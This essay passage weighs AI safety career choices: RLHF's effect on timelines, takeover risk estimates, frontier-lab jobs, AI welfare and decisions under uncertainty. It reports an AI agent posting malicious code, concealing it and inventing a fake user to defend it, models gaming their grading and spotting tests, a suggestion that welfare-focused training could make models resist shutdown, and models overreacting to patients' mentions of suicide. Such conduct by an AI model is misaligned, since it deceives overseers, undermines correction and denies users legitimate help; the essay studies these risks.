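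Christiano expected simple versions of RLHF to run into trouble, because people can't always tell whether an AI's actions will have good consequences. He wanted to study harder methods, such as having AI systems debate each other to help a human judge. Those methods also depend on learning from costly human judgements. Most researchers he spoke to before 2017 thought that was impractical, so he decided to show that it could work.

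Christiano defended this decision in 2023, soon after ChatGPT's success. He argued that it is hard to make progress on difficult alignment problems before anyone has built the basic solution and seen how it fails. Critics said RLHF had made AI more useful and profitable, and so hastened the arrival of dangerous systems. Christiano replied that RLHF was still a minor part of what made AI products valuable, and that companies would have developed it once it mattered to them. He also thought that holding AI back by keeping it unhelpful would lead to faster and more abrupt progress later. He guessed that he was among the 100 people who had done most to speed up AI in those years, but not among the top ten, and that he had brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days.

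Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion forum LessWrong, disagreed. He thought ChatGPT alone had added the equivalent of about $10 billion to investment in AI, and that most of its success came from RLHF. Christiano thought the free, simple chat interface mattered more, and that training on examples of good conversations would have worked about as well as RLHF.

Their estimates were closer than they had first seemed. Habryka was counting $10 billion out of a yearly total of $200–500 billion, or 2–5%, which Christiano found plausible. Christiano then estimated that powerful AI would have arrived one to four weeks later if OpenAI had not released ChatGPT. Habryka's estimate was eight to sixteen weeks, and he also worried that the release had drawn Google and Microsoft into a race.

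Outsiders guessed that Microsoft had trained its Bing chatbot without RLHF. The chatbot behaved so badly that Habryka considered it commercially unviable, and he took this as evidence that RLHF mattered a great deal. Others replied that Microsoft might have trained it poorly. The chatbot could also search the web, which gave hostile users another way to manipulate it, so a lack of RLHF was not the only possible reason it behaved worse than ChatGPT.

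If companies would have developed RLHF anyway, Christiano deserves less credit for its benefits and less blame for its harms. His argument depends on when they would have developed it. If they would have had RLHF by late 2022 without him, ChatGPT would have appeared at about the same time, and his work gave safety researchers a few years' head start with almost no harm. If they would have needed until 2024, his work also brought the commercial boom forward. Habryka noted that the only other company with its own RLHF system was Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI staff. Christiano was sure that other companies would have built one, but nobody can check this.

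Christiano also conceded that the head start had been worth less than he had hoped. The harder methods he planned to build on RLHF needed models about 100 times larger than he had expected, so safety researchers could have worked on something else in the meantime.

Some people object to this kind of training for reasons other than speed. *Why Even Experts Don't Know What to Do About AI Risk* (2026), an essay that Luc Brinkman co-wrote, drew a comment from a health software developer whose company still uses older models because newer ones react so nervously when a patient mentions suicide. The developer suspects that companies' training improves test results but makes models worse at whatever it leaves out. This is one person's experience, but it describes a drawback that neither Christiano nor Habryka was considering.

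By November 2026, Christiano's warnings were much starker. In the first of three Hinton Lectures in Toronto, he said there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. According to *'Sock puppets'*, by the journalist Shivaune Field (2026), the worry is that training rewards models for high scores, not for helping people, and that they are learning to game the grading. As an example, Christiano described a test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which a Claude agent posted malicious code on a public site. When a person stood in its way, it hid what it had done and created a false user to argue that the code was reasonable.

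Christiano himself had made a similar point in September in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026). Training agents to get as much reward as they can could motivate them to undermine human control, seek power and cover their tracks. He wrote that recent incidents show this is more than a theoretical possibility. *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026) reports that he expects better grading to help only for the next few generations of models. In a lecture covered in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026), he said that testing is also getting harder, because models can notice a test and adjust to what they think the evaluator wants.

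None of this is a retraction, because the warning concerns reinforcement learning in general, where the reward can also come from an automatic check. Even in 2023, Christiano expected models to mislead the people grading them, and he wanted realistic examples to study. A critic could reply that RLHF helped companies sell the assistants whose revenue paid for today's agents. Since both sides expected something like the recent incidents, those incidents are weak evidence about whether the early work did good or harm.

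Christiano has changed his view of how urgent the danger is. In his September statement, he put the risk of losing control of AI at 4% over the next year and 15% over three years. In November he told Patel that the one-year risk was closer to 10% than to 1%. In the lecture quoted in *Driverless* (Wells, 2026), he called a takeover within three years "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. That figure isn't comparable with the 15%, which allowed for the chance that people slow down.

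*OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Christiano has also said companies should stop working on better algorithms "right now". He still joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit and its safety committee. He doesn't think the industry is on track to make the risk acceptable, but he believes OpenAI could reduce it substantially if it acts well.

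### Jobs at frontier AI companies

Some newcomers will get a job offer from a company whose work they think is dangerous. 80,000 Hours consulted 22 people about taking such jobs and published 11 anonymous answers. The table groups the answers roughly by position.

| Position on jobs that advance capabilities | Answers | Exceptions and conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly against | 3 | Research that a cautious team keeps strictly private; companies that don't push the frontier; teams that care about alignment |
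| Sceptical by default | 1 | Work with a big payoff of some other kind |
| Depends on the job or project | 4 | Junior jobs that build skills; safety research that can't avoid advancing capabilities |
| Broadly in favour | 3 | Staff should speak up, stay able to leave, or improve trust between companies |

The counts are a poor guide to expert opinion as a whole, because 80,000 Hours chose people it knew to have a range of views, and half of them didn't answer. The conditions respondents attached to their views are more informative. Even one of the strongest opponents would accept some capabilities research if a careful team did it in private, and one of the supporters would want a researcher who discovers how to build AGI six months sooner to consider not telling their employer.

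Several of the opponents' objections were to publishing the work as much as to doing it. One opponent advised getting a clear statement from an employer that its research will always stay closed, and avoiding colleagues who would be sad not to publish exciting papers. Someone early in their career would give up a lot by following this advice.

One supporter thought the risk depends mostly on whether the leading companies can trust one another enough to agree on safety rules. By this person's test, a job is worth taking if you can honestly lower one company's estimate of the chance that a rival will betray it by about 1%, while 0.1% might be too little. A junior employee probably couldn't measure this. The same person thought that anyone who can't judge such relationships should probably stay out of capabilities research.

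Three respondents gave advice that applies to juniors or students. One thought that someone early in their career should probably accept an offer from a leading company if it suits them better than their other options. This person argued that, on a wide range of views, the skills gained would probably do more good than a junior's contribution to capabilities would do harm. Another would support taking a junior job to learn, but only with precautions against a change in values, and thought that taking a job to lobby colleagues about risk made sense only at a very senior level. The third told students not to worry much about their projects, but advised against working on the main obstacles to AGI without a clear safety benefit or careful precautions, and did not consider gaining skills a good enough reason. This person thought most academic machine learning would be fine because it doesn't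 address those obstacles.

The first two of these also warned about changing one's views to fit in. People who join a company to learn may make friends there, come to admire the systems they build, and conclude that the risk is overblown without hearing any argument that would have convinced them before they joined. Suggested precautions included keeping friends who worry about AI risk, reading new work on it, and spending part of a career outside the companies.

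Suppose the newcomer in the running example considers spending two years at a company on work like the assistant method, at −10.25 units a year, and then eight years on the interpretability tool. The company experience makes them 50% more effective, so each later year is worth 35.25 units instead of 23.5.

- Two years at the company, then the tool: 2 × (−10.25) + 8 × 35.25 = 261.5
- Ten years on the tool: 10 × 23.5 = 235
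- Ten years at the company: 10 × (−10.25) = −102.5

The company job is the better start only if the newcomer's chance of leaving after two years is above (235 + 102.5) ÷ (261.5 + 102.5), or about 93%. If the experience made them twice as effective, the threshold would fall to about 74%. These calculations use the newcomer's present credences. Someone who stayed because of good arguments might be right to stay, but would find it hard to tell good arguments from the influence of colleagues and a high salary.

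The answers are now more than two years old. They informed 80,000 Hours' career review *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), which the organisation substantially updated in August 2024. The review's recommendation is "it's complicated". 80,000 Hours thinks some jobs in safety research, information security and governance may be among the best ways to reduce risk, partly because company staff can study stronger models with more computing power. It expects most other jobs, including sales, fundraising and research on more powerful models, mainly to speed up dangerous progress. It advises people to avoid those jobs unless they trust the company's leadership enough to feel the company's success would be very good for the world.

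80,000 Hours judges a job more by its main effect than by its title. It thinks building larger models speeds up AI progress the most, and adapting finished models does so less. It cites RLHF as alignment work that arguably sped up the field, but guesses that much alignment research still reduces risk. It doesn't rule out taking a harmful job now for the good it allows later, but it is wary of this argument because people can use it to excuse almost anything.

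The review also gives practical reasons why people stay too long. Pay packages often reward staff for staying, and until May 2024 OpenAI used financial pressure to get departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise it. The review recommends keeping savings, friends and intellectual influences outside the company, and asking regularly whether you could still leave. It also discloses, as a possible conflict of interest, that Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded 80,000 Hours' largest funder, is married to Anthropic's president, who owns shares in both Anthropic and OpenAI.

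Some critics think the review is far too permissive. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, told 80,000 Hours in an interview that taking a job building frontier models to gain skills or influence is indefensible for anyone who shares his view of the danger. He estimates that only hundreds or perhaps a few thousand people push the frontier forward in the most dangerous ways, and says a newcomer can learn about AI in many other places. He would still accept a safety job at a company after checking that its safety work is genuine and won't advance capabilities.

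Remmelt Ellen complained to 80,000 Hours that its job board listed jobs such as IT support and product management at OpenAI and Anthropic, with no warning about those companies' conduct. 80,000 Hours removed one listing. Ellen's deeper objection is that even sincere safety staff can help a company look responsible, which may help it attract talented idealists and avoid stricter rules. Others replied that capabilities researchers would probably take safety less seriously if they never met anyone who worried about it, and that only insiders can blow the whistle. Ellen granted that this might justify some of the jobs, if employees really do speak out.

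In September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned and said he was leaving the industry. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate given the pressure to compete, though he didn't call it fake. He also thought that researchers who see the danger carry on because they expect a rival to move faster if they stop.

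Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon and stayed. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%, and said that Anthropic was trying its best but didn't yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. The two men apparently had similar views of the danger, but Coxon worked on pretraining, the initial stage of training that gives a model most of its abilities, while Hubinger works on alignment. Both decisions are therefore compatible with the career review, which would have advised most people against Coxon's job and might have recommended Hubinger's.

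Coxon's departure may have mattered more as publicity than as lost labour. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, and that Senator Bernie Sanders agreed with him and said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development. A newcomer who turns down a job shouldn't expect similar publicity. But turning it down avoids the problem of leaving later, which seems to be the greatest risk in taking the job, based on the sums above.

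The case for spending a few years training at a company also depends on how much time is left before AI research is automated. In his September statement, Christiano noted OpenAI's prediction that it might be able to automate AI research fully within 18 months. His own estimate ranged from several months to several years. If the shorter estimates are right, a junior researcher who joins a company now to learn may do the harm without ever getting to use the skills.

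### Protections for AI systems

In the disputes over RLHF and company jobs, everyone was concerned about harm to people. AI welfare researchers study whether AI systems can also be harmed and, if so, what developers should do. None of the newcomer's three worldviews accounts for harm to AI systems.

On 8 October 2026, Anthropic announced a ban on "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" towards its models, which took effect on 12 November. *Can AI 'feel' pain?* (Business Standard, 2026) reports that the ban applies only in extreme cases and doesn't cover ordinary frustration, dark themes in fiction, or research. Anthropic has said it is highly uncertain whether its models have moral status, meaning whether they matter for their own sake. A ban this narrow doesn't affect most users, so it could be a reasonable precaution even for someone who thinks models probably feel nothing.

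Mustafa Suleyman, the head of AI at Microsoft, argues that AI systems are not conscious and do not suffer. According to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants to protect its AI's feelings* (2026), he later called protecting their welfare "very dangerous". In his view, telling models in training that their welfare matters will make them very hard to control. Presumably, a model that has learned to treat its own interests as important would have more reason to resist being retrained or switched off.

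Suleyman's two claims need separate answers. If models can't suffer, protecting them does them no good, but it might still be harmless. If protection makes them hard to control, it could be dangerous even if they do suffer. Suppose a welfare project does 60 units of good if models can suffer and none if they can't, and makes control harder at a cost of 6 units either way. If p is the probability that models can suffer, the project does good in expectation when:

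60 × p > 6, or p > 0.10

Someone who puts p at 1% should oppose the project and someone who puts it at 20% should support it, even though they agree about every effect. They could also agree about p but disagree about the size of the harm. If the harm were 1 unit instead of 6, the threshold would fall below 2%.

The harm depends on what the project involves. Suleyman objects to what developers tell models in training, and a rule about how customers behave doesn't require developers to tell a model anything. Neither does a study that looks for signs of distress inside a model and keeps the results out of its training. Models could still pick up the idea from public text about such rules, but a newcomer could choose a welfare project that avoids most of what Suleyman fears. Such research could even support his side, since a good test that found nothing resembling suffering would lower p.

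His prediction about control is easier to test than whether models are conscious. Researchers could train two copies of a model in the same way, except that one copy's training text includes statements that its welfare matters. They could then compare how often each copy resists correction or shutdown. The result would apply only to models like the ones they tested, and models that detect a test might behave differently.

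A commenter on *Why Even Experts Don’t Know What to Do About AI Risk* suspects that some current methods of controlling AI hurt the models and make it harder to create future AI systems that care about others. In the commenter's view, strict constraints damage a mind that developers formed from human writing, and they train some users to get better at breaking the rules. The commenter proposed an experiment on a simple system to check part of this. Suleyman and the commenter each think the other's approach will produce more dangerous AI, so a newcomer can't settle the matter by deciding to put human safety first.

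### Leaving or staying when the sign is unclear

Jesse Clifton believed for about six years that reducing s-risks, the risks of suffering on an astronomical scale, was the most important thing in the world. In January 2025 he stepped down as head of the Center on Long-Term Risk, which does research to reduce them. He had become convinced that nobody can say whether such work reduces or increases total suffering in expectation, and he didn't think someone with that view should run the organisation. He later co-wrote the paper on bracketing and helped judge the competition for critiques of cluelessness.

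He kept a part-time role at the centre to help with the transition and took another at Polaris Ventures, a funder, where he would lead animal welfare grants and help with AI-related ones. He thought his moral views were more likely to favour animal welfare than his old work, but he wasn't confident that animal welfare avoided the same problem.

The organisation's conceptual researchers, including Anthony DiGiovanni, came to similar conclusions, while the other staff and the board still favoured the old priorities. The people who changed their minds were those who had studied the question most closely, perhaps because they understood it best. But they had also worked together for years, and people who find an argument compelling are more likely to spend years on it, so their judgements are not independent.

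Tristan Cook and Mia Taylor took over. Both had begun their careers on the centre's summer fellowship and said they owed a lot to Clifton's mentorship. They agreed that long-term consequences are hard to predict and that people are probably unaware of many important considerations. They also saw a particular difficulty in trying to prevent outcomes that are already very unlikely. They still believed the work should continue, and planned to refine the centre's strategy in response to these concerns. Taylor's commitment was provisional, with four months set aside to explore other options.

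Clifton and his successors had the same facts, had read the same arguments, had access to the same colleagues, and wanted the same thing. They differed over how much an unanswered argument should count against continuing, and perhaps over what each of them could usefully do instead. Clifton had an alternative he thought somewhat more defensible. Someone without one could accept his whole argument and still have no reason to leave, because if nobody can tell whether the work does good or harm, nobody can tell whether leaving it is an improvement.

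Karnofsky has similar doubts. In an 80,000 Hours interview in October 2025, he said he tends to think his chance of doing good overall is "worse than 51/49". *Why Even Experts Don’t Know What to Do About AI Risk*, which quotes him at length, restates this as a 49% chance that he is making things worse. He put the odds even closer to 50/50, since he expects the chance to approach 50% as people discover more considerations. He accepts that his final impact may be negative, but he still considers AI safety a great cause and is excited to work on it.

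A project can be worth doing even if it is about as likely to do harm as good. Suppose a project does 10 units of foreseeable good and has unpredictable side effects that are equally likely to be worth +1,000 or −1,000. The total is either +1,010 or −990, but the average is +10. Christiano seemed to have something like this in mind when he wrote, in an online discussion of his own research, that about half of all well-intentioned actions probably make the world worse in hindsight. He thought that people who try seriously to do good should usually worry more about achieving nothing than about doing harm.

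Alternatively, the large effects may be the ones the researcher is aiming for, and nobody can tell whether they will be good or bad. If success would do 1,000 units of good and failure 1,000 units of harm, a 51% chance of success gives an expected value of 510 − 490 = 20. If failure would do 5% more harm than that, the expected value is 510 − 514.5 = −4.5. At odds this close, Karnofsky's estimate of how likely he is to do good can't show that his work is worth doing, because the answer depends on small differences between the possible benefit and harm that nobody can measure. Clifton would add that the evidence doesn't support a figure as exact as 51%.

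Karnofsky and Clifton agree about more than their decisions suggest. Karnofsky said that people who want a smaller but more reliably positive effect should consider farm animal welfare or global poverty, and he thought odds of 60/40 were more reasonable for work with a limited scope. Clifton moved partly into animal welfare, while Karnofsky prefers to keep trying for a much larger effect and accept that it might turn out to be harmful.

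The larger the effect a researcher hopes for, the less feedback they may get about whether they are having it. The same essay describes "hidden failure", in which a project does nothing useful or makes things worse even though it may have users, citations and funding, and all of the researcher's friends may think it a success. According to the essay, experts can still often give specific reasons why a proposed project is unlikely to help, so asking them is worthwhile even when nobody can predict the total effect.

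Karnofsky usually tells people who ask him for career advice to list the options that seem like they could be the best, then choose the one that suits them and that they have the most energy for. A newcomer who can't decide between the interpretability tool and the audit could do that. But enthusiasm doesn't help decide which projects belong on the list, because people can be just as enthusiastic about a harmful one.
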